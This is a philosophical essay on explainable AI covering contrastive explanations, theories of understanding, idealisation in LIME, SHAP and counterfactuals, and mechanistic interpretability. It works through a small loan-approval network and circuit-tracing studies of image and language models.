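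A lender could use the choice of comparison to its advantage. It can direct an applicant's attention to his debts by comparing him with somebody who has the same income, or to his salary by comparing him with somebody who has the same debts. Both comparisons would be accurate. For photographs, a common reference is an entirely black picture, so the heatmap explains why the network responded differently to this bird than to blackness, which hardly anybody wants to know. Peter Lipton held that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, since otherwise it is unclear where an answer should begin.

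The person who asks is the obvious one to choose the foil (the alternative outcome), but Miller warns that people often leave it implicit and that it may be difficult to get them to state it. Using "not refused" as the foil helps little, because by Peter Lipton's argument the explanation would then have to include all the causes of the refusal. A system could ask for the foil or guess it from what the person probably found abnormal. Wachter and colleagues would offer several counterfactuals, taking into account what the person can change.

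It seems right to let the applicant choose the reference case if he has one in mind, and to make the lender state it whenever the lender chooses. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment may want to be compared with someone who differs from him only in age or address. The lender can do this without disclosing a real customer's finances by entering an invented person into the network and reporting the score.

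### What it takes to understand

Choosing a good foil settles which question to answer, but the applicant may still not understand the answer. Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires, and Erasmus and colleagues compare three views. Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory and meets basic standards of consistency and fit with the evidence. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Michael Strevens holds that understanding is grasping a correct explanation, and he describes grasping as a psychological state. Kareem Khalifa also speaks of grasping, but describes it as a cognitive state that resembles scientific knowledge.

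De Regt and Khalifa would disagree about whether a student understands global warming if she knows only that rising carbon dioxide causes it. As Páez presents the dispute, Khalifa holds that understanding is knowing explanations. De Regt replies that the student merely knows the cause, and that to understand the warming she would also need a model of the climate, including the greenhouse effect, that connects the cause to the result. Khalifa could answer that she understands only a little, because one sentence about carbon dioxide is very little of the explanation.

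On de Regt's view, someone who has the loan network's rule understands a good deal about the network, because they can tell at once that another €2,000 of debt hurts an application more above €30,000 than below. A radiologist with a printout of 11 million weights can't see anything comparable about the mammogram network. De Regt's standard also varies with time and training. In the seventeenth century, physicists found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact. A century later, after Newton's success, they treated action at a distance as a model of intelligibility. Researchers who work on neural networks every day may likewise come to find things intelligible that baffle everyone else.

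All three views fit the premise from which Erasmus and colleagues start, that understanding takes an explanation and something more. They think complexity damages only the understanding, so they propose to remedy it by interpretation, a process that starts from one explanation and produces another that is easier to understand. For the loan network, the first explanation can be the full derivation of the refusal from four laws and two facts. For everybody whose debts exceed €30,000 and whose income exceeds their debts, the first three laws reduce to score = x1 − 3·x2 + 6, from which the same refusal follows. Erasmus and colleagues call this a partial interpretation, because the premises change but the conclusion stays the same. In a total interpretation the conclusion changes as well, for example when "radiologically white tissue" replaces an unexplained variable throughout. An interpretation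 is local if it covers only some of the cases that the original explanation covered. The formula above is local and exact, while LIME's local surrogates only approximate the network.

This view helps us think about simplification, because it makes us ask how the short explanation relates to the long one. It fits other methods less well. Beisbart and Räz object that researchers usually have no explanation to interpret, and counterfactuals strengthen the objection, because a program can find one by trying inputs on a network without access to its weights. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that the full derivation exists whether or not anyone looks at it, but then interpreting is no longer something a person does to an explanation they have.

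Another reason Páez prefers the term "understandable AI" is that XAI methods are too varied to share a definition of "explanation" (some produce rules, others decision trees or typical examples), but they all aim to make a system understood. He considers understanding an ability, so people understand a network to the degree that they can use what they know about it, for instance to say what would have happened with a different input, to repair the network or even to game it. Wachter and colleagues had separated helping people act from helping them understand, but Páez thinks the two belong together.

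### An explanation that merely satisfies

If understanding depends on the person, explainability may too. Zednik, whose framework Beisbart and Räz summarise, argues that the people involved with a system need different kinds of knowledge. Its creators typically ask how it turns inputs into outputs, which calls for a description of the algorithm and its implementation. A person affected by a decision is more likely to ask why the system did what it did, which calls for a description of the task it performs. In *Explanatory Pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define a system as explainable by a person to an audience to the extent that the person can convey information that lets the audience draw the inferences it needs for its purposes.

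The worry about all such accounts is that an explanation can suit people simply by pleasing them. People are poor judges of their own understanding. Beisbart and Räz cite work suggesting that hindsight and overconfidence strongly influence whether people feel they have understood something. Miller notes that if the goal is to win trust, a less likely explanation that the listener finds more convincing may sometimes work better. He presents this as a case where the explainer and the listener have different goals, but a loan applicant who later learned he had been given such an explanation would say that the lender had deceived him.

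Juan Durán distinguishes what an explanation is from how people deliver it. Different audiences need different information, but in his view this doesn't affect the structure of a genuine explanation. Knoks and Raleigh agree and think the criticism applies to Miller's review. They also doubt that we can learn from lay people's reports when a simplified model has left out too much. This seems correct to a point, since we can't use surveys of how people explain things to check whether a particular heatmap matches a particular network.

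Pragmatists can reasonably reply, however, that they never proposed to measure satisfaction. Páez follows Petri Ylikoski in treating understanding as something people show by what they can do, so others can check it. Beisbart and Räz add that people may care about different questions, but whether someone has answered a given question is an objective fact. The asker chooses the contrast to be explained, and the network determines which differences produced it. This also closes the gap Kitcher and Salmon found in van Fraassen's account, at least for this kind of question, because changing the positions of the planets would not change anybody's score.

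Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "We refused you because you owe more than €30,000," and he finds this clear and satisfying. If we then ask him whether someone with an income of €35,000 and debts of €29,000 would be approved, he will probably say yes. But the network outputs 0.6 for that person, which means a refusal, so he has misunderstood the rule even though the explanation satisfied him.

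Such a test covers only the inferences that somebody thought to ask about. A loan applicant needs to know which changes would get him the loan, and he could pass every test of that knowledge even if the network also lowered people's scores because of their race. He would have no reason to ask about race, since he can't act on the answer, but an auditor would. A lender may therefore give every applicant a suitable explanation and still leave the discrimination undiscovered, unless someone with a different purpose is also entitled to an explanation.

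## Can an explanation that simplifies the network still be a good one?

Near the refused applicant, the loan network is exactly the weighted sum x1 − 3·x2 + 6, and a LIME surrogate fitted closely around him has the same weights. If his debts fell to €20,000, this formula would give a score of 4 − 6 + 6 = 4, but the network would give 2. The formula is short because it leaves out the point below which debt counts less, and this omission also makes it wrong about people with smaller debts.

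Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would equal that model, and we wouldn't need the original.

The argument works for a second model that is supposed to stand in for the first on every input. It doesn't work for statements about part of the model's behaviour. "If your debts had been €30,000, the lender would have approved the loan" is true, and it is nowhere near equal to the network. The formula is also exact for some applicants, and we can even write down its error for others. As long as income exceeds debt,

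network's score = x1 − 3·x2 + 6 − 2·max(0, 3 − x2)

The last term is what the formula omits. It subtracts nothing at debts of €30,000 or more, and 2 points at €20,000.

For a large network, nobody has a correction term like that, which makes Rudin's next point more serious. A surrogate that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%, and people who can't tell which cases those are can't rely on the surrogate in their own case. Rudin infers that they can't trust the black box either, but that doesn't follow, because we can measure the black box's accuracy separately.

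A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that has no information about it. She thinks it is entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

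Other explanations leave out too much to be useful. In one of her examples, a heatmap of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as a heatmap of the evidence that it shows a flute. Both mark an area of the picture but don't show what the network did with it.

### Ideal gases and generous bats

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this sort of complaint the rationalisation objection. It says that post-hoc methods build a model that computes a different function from the original and matches its outputs imperfectly, and that a model with both defects probably doesn't give anyone much understanding. Fleisher accepts that these models have both defects but denies that this makes them unlikely to give much understanding, because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same defects.

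The usual example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant). It treats the molecules as if they did not interact, which is false. Physicists can correct it by adding terms:

PV = nRT · (1 + B·(n/V) + C·(n/V)² + …)

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. When the gas is thin, n/V is small and the extra terms are close to zero. The false assumption is then harmless, and we also learn from it that interactions between molecules hardly affect the pressure. Michael Strevens concludes that a good idealisation (a deliberate falsehood in a model) distorts only what makes no difference to the thing explained.

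Angela Potochnik also allows explanations to set aside factors that affect the outcome. Vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to other bats that have failed to find a meal. To explain how this could have evolved, biologists use a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to help each other. In the model, the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Sexual reproduction and limited numbers do affect how real bats evolve, but ignoring them makes it easier to see how bats benefit from returning favours. Catherine Elgin calls such models "true enough".

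Fleisher argues that LIME has the same virtues. Its models are simple, they give zero weight to features that made no important difference, and they focus on small changes to the input, the kind people can usually make. He mentions a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies until LIME showed that it was relying on snow in the background. LIME's linear model was useful here even though the classifier was not linear.

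A zero in a LIME explanation is harder to interpret than an omission in the gas law. If LIME may mention only one feature, it keeps the refused applicant's debt and gives his income a weight of zero. Someone who interprets that zero the way a physicist interprets the interactions missing from the gas law will conclude that income made no difference, although a further €15,000 of it would have brought an approval. On Potochnik's view, the zero could just mean that LIME's simplified model leaves income out. Unlike people who use the gas law, a loan applicant generally doesn't know which kind of falsehood he has been given.

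Fleisher also considers a sceptic who asks how we can check an idealised model of a network that we don't understand. He replies that we are in the same position with evolution and the climate, and that we judge models of them by their predictions and other scientific virtues. This is a good reply, and researchers who study a network are arguably better off than biologists, because they can run it again on any input they like. But the reply also implies that each method has to pass tests before we accept it, and Fleisher concedes that in many current uses the methods may not produce well-supported models.

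### Telling an idealisation from a deception

To save computation, the Dutch national health institute's model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the simplification. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how this case differs from the gas law, since both contain falsehoods.

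Her answer is a series of checks. A researcher first states the purpose of the explanation in its setting, such as helping an applicant get a different decision. The researcher then says what kind of idealisation the method uses and why it suits that purpose. Next, the researcher turns the standards behind the idealisation into testable rules and checks how the result looks to the people who receive it. The idealisation fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages don't fit together.

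For the rules, Sullivan works from Strevens's view. Let b be the black box, e the explanatory model and X the full set of input features:

- Map: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- Elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- Prob: the probability that the chosen rule holds for x is above some threshold t.

The formula for the refused applicant fails Map because it gives 4 where the network gives 2. As in deletion tests, whether the one-feature LIME explanation passes Elimination depends on what counts as removing his income. If we replace his income with €50,000, the lender still refuses him, so income looks irrelevant, but if we replace it with €60,000, the lender approves him.

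LIME and SHAP also fail Map. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which even the best method approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. Under Prob, 85% might be good enough for a developer looking for common faults. But an applicant wants the actual reason for a particular refusal, and Sullivan doubts that even an 80% threshold would be high enough to identify its cause.

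She knows of no experiment that tests Elimination directly, but there is indirect evidence against both LIME and SHAP. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone could manipulate these methods to hide the feature that mattered most. Because both methods run the model on altered inputs, a dishonest lender could build a model that gives fair results on inputs that look artificial but discriminates against real applicants.

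Sullivan's checks apply to counterfactuals too, because a true counterfactual can still mislead. Defenders of counterfactuals point out that they can't be false, since the program obtains them from the black box itself. But the program has to pick a few out of a great many, which suggests to the reader that the others matter less. Truth is therefore not sufficient for a good explanation, and the gas law shows that it isn't necessary either.

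The last check, whether the audience knows where the simplification stops working, seems the easiest to act on. Physicists know roughly where the gas law stops working. The lender could tell the applicant where its explanation does by adding a few words: "For debts above €30,000, each extra €1,000 lowers your score by 0.3, as long as your income is higher than your debts."

### Is it enough to track what the system does?

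In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli distinguishes an explanation's completeness, realism (faithfulness to how the system computes its outputs) and interpretability. For the most complex networks, Zerilli thinks explainable AI researchers are broadly right to put interpretability first, even if this makes explanations somewhat less complete or realistic. Zerilli limits this claim to explanations that help people assess whether a decision was justified.

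Zerilli bases his account on how we explain each other's actions. We might say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she wanted to rehabilitate the offender and believed he was remorseful, and we don't expect a record of her brain activity. The philosopher Daniel Dennett extended this approach to machines. A chess computer is much easier to predict if we treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win than if we trace its circuits. According to Zerilli, an explanation of roughly this form is often enough if it also lets people track the system's behaviour.

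Zerilli's condition looks right only if tracking means that people can use the explanation to predict the effects of interventions as well as the pattern in past decisions. Suppose everyone the lender has refused lives in the north of a city and everyone it has approved lives in the south. "The lender wants to avoid northerners" then fits every past decision, although the loan network has no information about addresses. The explanation also wrongly implies that a refused applicant would be approved if he moved south. An auditor who relied on it would accuse the lender of the wrong thing, much as Rudin says ProPublica did with COMPAS.

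Páez also gives up truth as a requirement, at least for understanding. He thinks a surrogate need only be "true enough" of the network, and "causal enough" for the user to see how its parts depend on each other. One of his examples is a set of short decision lists that predicted stroke risk about as accurately as some much less readable models. But Letham and colleagues built those lists to predict strokes, not to imitate a network, so they are better evidence for Rudin's position than for surrogates. Páez is less hopeful about heatmaps. In a user study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, heatmaps gave participants very limited help in predicting a network's output for new images.

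Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, proposes "bounded factivity", or truth within limits the researcher states openly, for scientific uses of machine learning. Oh notes that the reasons human experts give afterwards often don't match how they decided, yet we still rely on experts with a good record. This is a better argument for relying on an expert's judgement than for relying on the expert's account of it. Oh also excludes methods that do no better than assigning importance at random, so the defence can't show that any given method qualifies.

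### Methods that fail as idealisations

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should look different for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea as a "sanity check", comparing saliency maps of trained networks with maps of untrained networks that had the same design but random weights. Annika Schuster and Florian Boge, in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, report that the maps were strikingly similar and that most kinds of saliency map fail the test. A network with random weights can't recognise a husky, so a map that looks the same for both networks can't be showing how the trained one does it. One reason for the similarity may be that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, as Rudin remarks, and the edges are in the picture whatever the weights are.

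The result also depends on how we draw and compare the maps. If we change the output weight on h2 in the loan network from −2 to 4, the refused applicant's score becomes 2.5 and his gradient changes from (1, −3) to (1, 3). The gradients differ only in the sign of the second number, so a heatmap that showed just the size of each number would be identical for both networks, although more debt lowers his score in one and raises it in the other. A method can therefore fail the check because of how its maps are displayed. Passing is weak evidence too, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

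Another problem is that XAI methods often appear to disagree, as Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 in work that Fleisher cites. LIME and SHAP, for instance, might name different features as the most important for the same output. Such disagreement shows that something is wrong only if the methods answer the same question. The gradient and the Shapley values answered different questions when they disagreed about the applicant whose debts exceeded their income. Even when the questions differ, though, a lender can pick the explanation that suits it, which Sullivan calls explanation hacking.

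The most general criticism comes from Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), who, according to Oh, demonstrated that many popular post-hoc methods perform no better than random attribution. An example shows how this could happen with methods whose attributions must add up to the gap between two scores. When the refused applicant is compared with someone who has the same income but debts of €20,000, and therefore a score of 2, both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give debt an attribution of −2.5. A second network's score, at that income, might fall from 2 to −1.5 as debts rise from €20,000 to €30,000, then climb to −0.5 at the applicant's €35,000 and keep climbing. This network would give the two people the same scores as the first, so the attribution would again be −2.5. But an extra €1,000 of debt would lower the applicant's score by 0.3 on the first network and raise it by 0.2 on the second.

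Someone who knew only the attribution, and thought the two networks equally likely, could do no better than chance at predicting whether more debt would hurt him. This depends on both assumptions. If we knew that the lender's network never rewards debt, we could rule out the second network. And if we could run the network, we could try debts of €36,000 and look at the score. According to Oh, Bilodeau and colleagues also found that methods carefully designed for a specific task can give reliable insights. The attribution of −2.5 was correct as an account of how the gap divides between income and debt, and it misleads only people who use it to answer a different question.

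### Criteria for robust explanations

Explanations usually can't be checked against a known correct answer, so Schuster and Boge proposed in 2025 to judge them by their consistency. They borrowed an idea from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies." If several methods with different weaknesses give the same result, that result is less likely to be an artefact of any one method.

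Their criterion of *explanatory robustness* requires different methods with the same goal to give matching explanations of the same output, and different explanations of different outputs. Before anyone compares methods, each has to pass a test of its own, *explanation method robustness*. Write z for an input together with its output, E(z) for the method's explanation of it, and d′ and d for suitable measures of distance:

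- if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(E(z₁), E(z₂)) < δ
- if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(E(z₁), E(z₂)) > δ′

In other words, similar cases should get similar explanations, and dissimilar cases should get dissimilar ones. The researcher sets the four tolerances to suit the context. Schuster and Boge use the criteria to sort existing results and did no new experiments. The sanity check results violate a version of the second condition that applies to whole networks, and the husky and flute examples violate the version above. In one comparison they describe, no method fully met the first condition, though gradient-based methods came closer than methods that treat the network as a black box.

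Schuster and Boge admit that robustness doesn't guarantee correctness, but they present it as necessary for trust. Even that seems too strong. With an income of €40,000, someone who owes €29,990 has a gradient of (1, −1) and someone who owes €30,010 has a gradient of (1, −3), so two nearly identical people get quite different explanations. Meanwhile, the refused applicant has the same gradient as someone with his debts and an income of €100,000, whom the lender approves. The gradient breaks both conditions, yet it is exactly right about the network each time, because the network itself changes abruptly at €30,000 of debt and behaves uniformly above it. Schuster and Boge can loosen the tolerances, and they offer a version of the second condition that allows some exceptions, but deciding how loose the tolerances should be takes some knowledge of the network.

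Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence if they share weaknesses. Slack and colleagues' result suggests that a model designed to fool LIME may well fool SHAP too. It is probably best to treat inconsistency between methods as a reason to investigate.

Other recent work focuses on the people who receive explanations. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warn that people tend to overtrust explanations and can therefore be deceived by ones that follow XAI's own best practice, and they demonstrate this in a user study. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, separates intentional from unintentional deception and attributes the problem to organisations' priorities and human biases as well as technical limits. Unlike a purely mathematical criterion, *SIDEs* allows for these concerns in its last check. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) says designers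 have to avoid both faithful explanations that nobody can use and readable stories that are only weakly connected to what the model did.

### Which errors matter

The formula x1 − 3·x2 + 6 gives the refused applicant a score of 4 at debts of €20,000, twice the correct figure. But suppose he only wants to know what single change would get him the loan. If his income stays the same, the formula and the network both approve him only if his debts are €30,000 or less. If his debts stay the same, both require an income of €55,000. The formula makes the same decision as the network for every change to either number alone, so its error doesn't affect the answer he needs.

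The formula would badly mislead someone with €20,000 of income and €15,000 of debt, because it gives that person 3.5, an approval, while the network gives 0.5, a refusal. It would also mislead the applicant if he planned to change his income and debts together and ended up with those figures.

A simplification can explain an output if it gives the same answer as the network for every change the question is about, and if the person using it knows which changes those are. To answer "why did the lender refuse me rather than approve me?", it has to match the network's decision but can get the scores wrong. To answer "why is my score 3.5 points lower than hers?", it has to get the scores right. A developer looking for common faults can accept a summary that is wrong about some cases.

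An auditor who asks whether race affects decisions needs a simplification that preserves what happens when race changes and everything else stays fixed, for every kind of applicant. Overall agreement with the network measures this poorly. A surrogate model could match the network in 99% of cases and leave out race, if race changed the decision only in the remaining 1%.

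## Does finding the mechanism inside the network explain its output?

An auditor can find out whether race affects the decisions of a lender's neural network by changing the race on each application and running the network again. But this doesn't show how the network gets from the application to the decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore also change numbers inside the network to find which parts produce an output and what each part does. Erasmus and colleagues think mechanistic explanations of networks exist whether or not anyone can follow them, but interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand.

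Whether a description of the parts explains an output depends on what makes an explanation causal. Philosophers have given three main answers.

### Processes, interventions and mechanisms

Wesley Salmon held that we explain an event by tracing the physical processes that led to it and the points where they met. In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), he defines a causal process as one that can carry a mark. A car that scrapes a wall keeps the scratch as it drives on. The car's shadow bends as it crosses the wall but regains its shape afterward, so the shadow is not a causal process. In the barometer example, causal processes lead from the falling air pressure to both the needle and the storm, but none leads from the needle to the storm.

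In a neural network, the processes are electric currents in a chip. If the lender moved its network to a different make of chip, the currents would change, but the reason for a refusal presumably wouldn't. Salmon's account also doesn't exclude irrelevant details. If a billiard player has chalked the cue, the cue ball carries both chalk and momentum to the next ball. Tracing the process doesn't tell us that only the momentum explains why that ball went into the pocket. Similarly, a complete record of a network's calculation doesn't tell us which parts of it explain the output.

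James Woodward's interventionism, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), supplies a test of relevance. X causes Y if Y would change under some intervention on X, meaning a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Wiping the chalk off the ball would not change where the next ball goes, but halving the momentum might. On this view, an explanation tells us what would have happened if things had been different. The counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues fit this account, where the interventions are on the inputs. According to Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Stefan Buijsman adds that a contrast explains an AI output only if it generalises. The statement "debts of €30,000 would have been enough" doesn't do that by itself.

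Philosophers known as the new mechanists ask how parts work together. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as a set of entities (the parts) and activities, organised so that they regularly lead from some starting conditions to an end. Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. A brain cell's firing may be one step in an account of memory, and channels opening and closing in the cell's membrane explain the firing. Rabiza notes that, in practice, researchers stop breaking a mechanism down when they reach parts that their science treats as unproblematic.

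For the loan network, the entities are the two inputs, the two hidden neurons and the output. The activities are multiplying, adding and replacing negative sums with zero. The organisation is that debt affects both hidden neurons, income affects only h1, and the output combines the two neurons.

Woodward's account fits well with the mechanists' account. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) says that a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they show where one could intervene. Researchers also use interventions to find out which parts matter.

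### Patching the loan network

For the refused applicant, both hidden neurons have an activation of 0.5. A second applicant has the same income but debts of €30,000, so her activations are h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and the lender approves her loan.

To see which neuron made the difference, we can run the network on his application and overwrite one or both of his activations with hers. Researchers call this activation patching. (In a related technique, ablation, they overwrite an activation with zero or with its average.)

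| h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (his) | 0.5 (his) | −0.5 | refusal |
| 0.5 (his) | 0 (hers) | 0.5 | refusal |
| 1 (hers) | 0.5 (his) | 0 | refusal |
| 1 (hers) | 0 (hers) | 1 | approval |

Neither change gets him the loan by itself, but both together do. The score depends only on these two neurons, so at least one of them must have caused the refusal. Yet neither seems to be a cause if a cause is something without which the outcome would have been different. Philosophers discuss the same problem using a firing squad in which two soldiers each fire a fatal shot, so the prisoner would still have died if only one of them had fired. Woodward handles such cases by also testing each variable while the others have values they didn't actually have. Changing h2 from 0.5 to 0 turns a refusal into an approval when h1 is set to 1, and so does changing h1 from 0.5 to 1 when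 h2 is set to 0. Both neurons therefore count as causes.

The puzzle arises only if we ask about the decision rather than the score. Patching h2 adds 1 point to the score and patching h1 adds 0.5, which together make up the 1.5-point difference between the two applicants. And if we change the debt itself, both neurons change at once, so the debt passes even the simplest test for being a cause of the refusal. We learn from the neurons that the debt led to the refusal by two routes. It reduced the income left over, and part of it was above the €30,000 mark.

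The result also depends on whose activations we patch in. Someone with the same debts as the refused applicant but an income of €55,000 has h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.5. Patching in only that person's h1 gives 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, an approval, while patching in only their h2 changes nothing. So when we use patching to explain an output, the explanation is contrastive, as it is with Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, and we can't say which neuron was responsible until we choose the foil.

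A real applicant can produce the combination h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0, for instance with €20,000 of income and €15,000 of debt. But in a network with thousands of neurons, patching may create a combination that no input would produce, and the network's response to it may reveal little about how the network normally works.

### From features to circuits

Nobody knows in advance what a neuron in a trained network responds to, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often look for features, which here means patterns of activation spread over many neurons. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first one's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Rabiza describes how Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, used one in 2023 to break a layer of 512 neurons down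 into more than 4,000 features. These included features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind comparison, a human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

At this stage, a label such as "Hebrew text" describes only a correlation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi adopt three conditions for an activation to represent something. It must carry information about that thing, the network must use the information, and an intervention must be able to make the network misrepresent the thing. In the loan network, h2 meets all three conditions for debt above €30,000. It varies with that debt, and setting it to zero changes scores. If we set it to 0.5 for the approved applicant, who owes exactly €30,000, her score falls from 1 to 0 and the lender refuses her, as if she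 owed more.

The next step is to propose a circuit, a part of the network that connects some inputs to some outputs and is thought to be responsible for a certain behaviour. The best-known early example is a group of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues published their work on it in 2020 and 2021, and Kästner and Crook (2024) describe the team's method in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*.

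Olah and colleagues generated images that made particular neurons as active as possible. They sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families according to what these images contained, such as lines, colour contrasts or curves. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors to see which earlier neurons contributed. Since generated images can mislead, they also checked how the neurons responded to ordinary photographs. To test whether the neurons detected only a few particular curved objects, they used artificial curves and found that colour and filling made no difference.

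Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of an empty network by hand, following the proposed algorithm. Detectors for simple stripes feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. The handmade version responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test because the hypothesis would probably have failed it if it were false. The result is strong evidence that the algorithm can detect curves. The case that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm rests more on the tracing of its connections, because two networks can respond alike and work differently. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, roughly 1% of the network, and finding it doesn't yet explain why InceptionV1 labelled a given photograph "husky".

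### Dallas, Texas, Austin

By 2025, researchers could trace how a large language model produced some individual answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which should end with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. A model might instead have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

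The researchers first trained a replacement for some of the model's layers. It approximates their calculations using sparse features that people can label. They then graphed which features activated which others for this one sentence. Features related to Dallas activated features related to Texas. These, together with features for naming a capital, raised the probability of "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so both guesses about the model were partly right.

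A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original. Suppressing the Texas features made "Austin" less likely. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". With Georgia features, it output "Atlanta". The intermediate step can therefore represent different states, which a direct association between two city names would not explain. This answers very well the contrastive question of why the model produced "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". It did so because its Texas features were active and its California features were not.

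Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they think they found only a small part of the mechanism. The graphs also don't show how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. For the other three quarters, we don't know whether the method missed a readable mechanism.

### Is this what philosophers mean by a mechanistic explanation?

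Kästner and Crook argue that it does, and that researchers should study complex networks the way biologists study organisms, whereas most XAI research applies one method to one question at a time. Their main example of what that approach misses is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing hadn't revealed the problem, and a heatmap would only have shown that the label mattered. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and can be used to predict similar mistakes with other labels.

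They also answer several objections. Nobody can inspect the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3 one by one, but patterns recur within a network, and researchers may be able to automate some of the search. Neuroscientists still don't have a full mechanistic account of the brain after decades of work, but they can't record every cell or repeat an experiment exactly, as researchers can with an artificial network. If a network's functions are spread over many neurons, the relevant parts may be patterns across those neurons, which can still be parts of a mechanism.

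These replies give good reasons to look for mechanisms, but they don't establish that the search will produce the account of the whole system that Kästner and Crook hope for. A curve circuit and some neurons in CLIP are a small sample, and they come from cases where the search succeeded.

Rabiza considers an objection from stricter mechanists, who say that a neural network is not a mechanism. A mechanistic explanation is supposed to describe real parts, and a complete one leaves no gaps. But most computers have no physical component for each artificial neuron. The neurons are numbers in a table, and the program multiplies whole tables at once. Rabiza replies that we can describe a computing mechanism by what its parts do, without saying what they are made of. Such a description is a "mechanism sketch", which leaves out the hardware. The omission is harmless unless the hardware affects the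 result, as it would if a self-driving car's processor were too slow to recognise images in time. The objection is even weaker on Woodward's account, because h2 only has to be something we can set to a different value, as the table above shows we can.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation in this field. It must be *model-level*, about the network and not the software around it. It must be *ontic*, describing things that are really in the network and not just a useful rule for predicting what the network does. It must be *causal-mechanistic*, following the process from input to output without gaps. And it must be *falsifiable*, so that some possible result would count against it.

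The first condition excludes the choice of each token, because separate software makes that choice from the language model's probabilities. Even a perfect explanation of the model therefore shows only why "Austin" was probable. If the software also runs web searches or combines several models, more of the explanation for the final answer lies outside the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the best explanation depends on the user's concepts and goals. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a coarser account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. This need not contradict the second condition, which sounds strict, because our goals determine how precise an answer we need, not whether it is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the field rests on a conjecture, which they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. If the conjecture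 is false of a network, searching that network might never produce the kind of explanation they want.

### Matching the outputs and matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer, on some stated range of inputs.

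Suppose the lender says that its network first works out how much income an applicant needs and then approves everyone who earns at least that much. The required income, in tens of thousands of euros, is

r = x2 + 1 + 2·max(0, x2 − 3)

For the refused applicant, r is 5.5, or €55,000. This procedure gives the same decision as the network for every possible applicant, so it is a behaviourally faithful account of the decisions, but none of the network's activations is 5.5.

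The lender could reply that the network does contain the number, but in another form. For debts of €30,000 or more, r = 4 + 3·h2, so we can work out the required income from h2 alone. Researchers test claims like this with a framework called causal abstraction. They match each variable in the proposed algorithm with some part of the network, make the same change to both, and check whether the two still give the same result. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of these changes after which the algorithm and the network agree, so a perfect score is 1.

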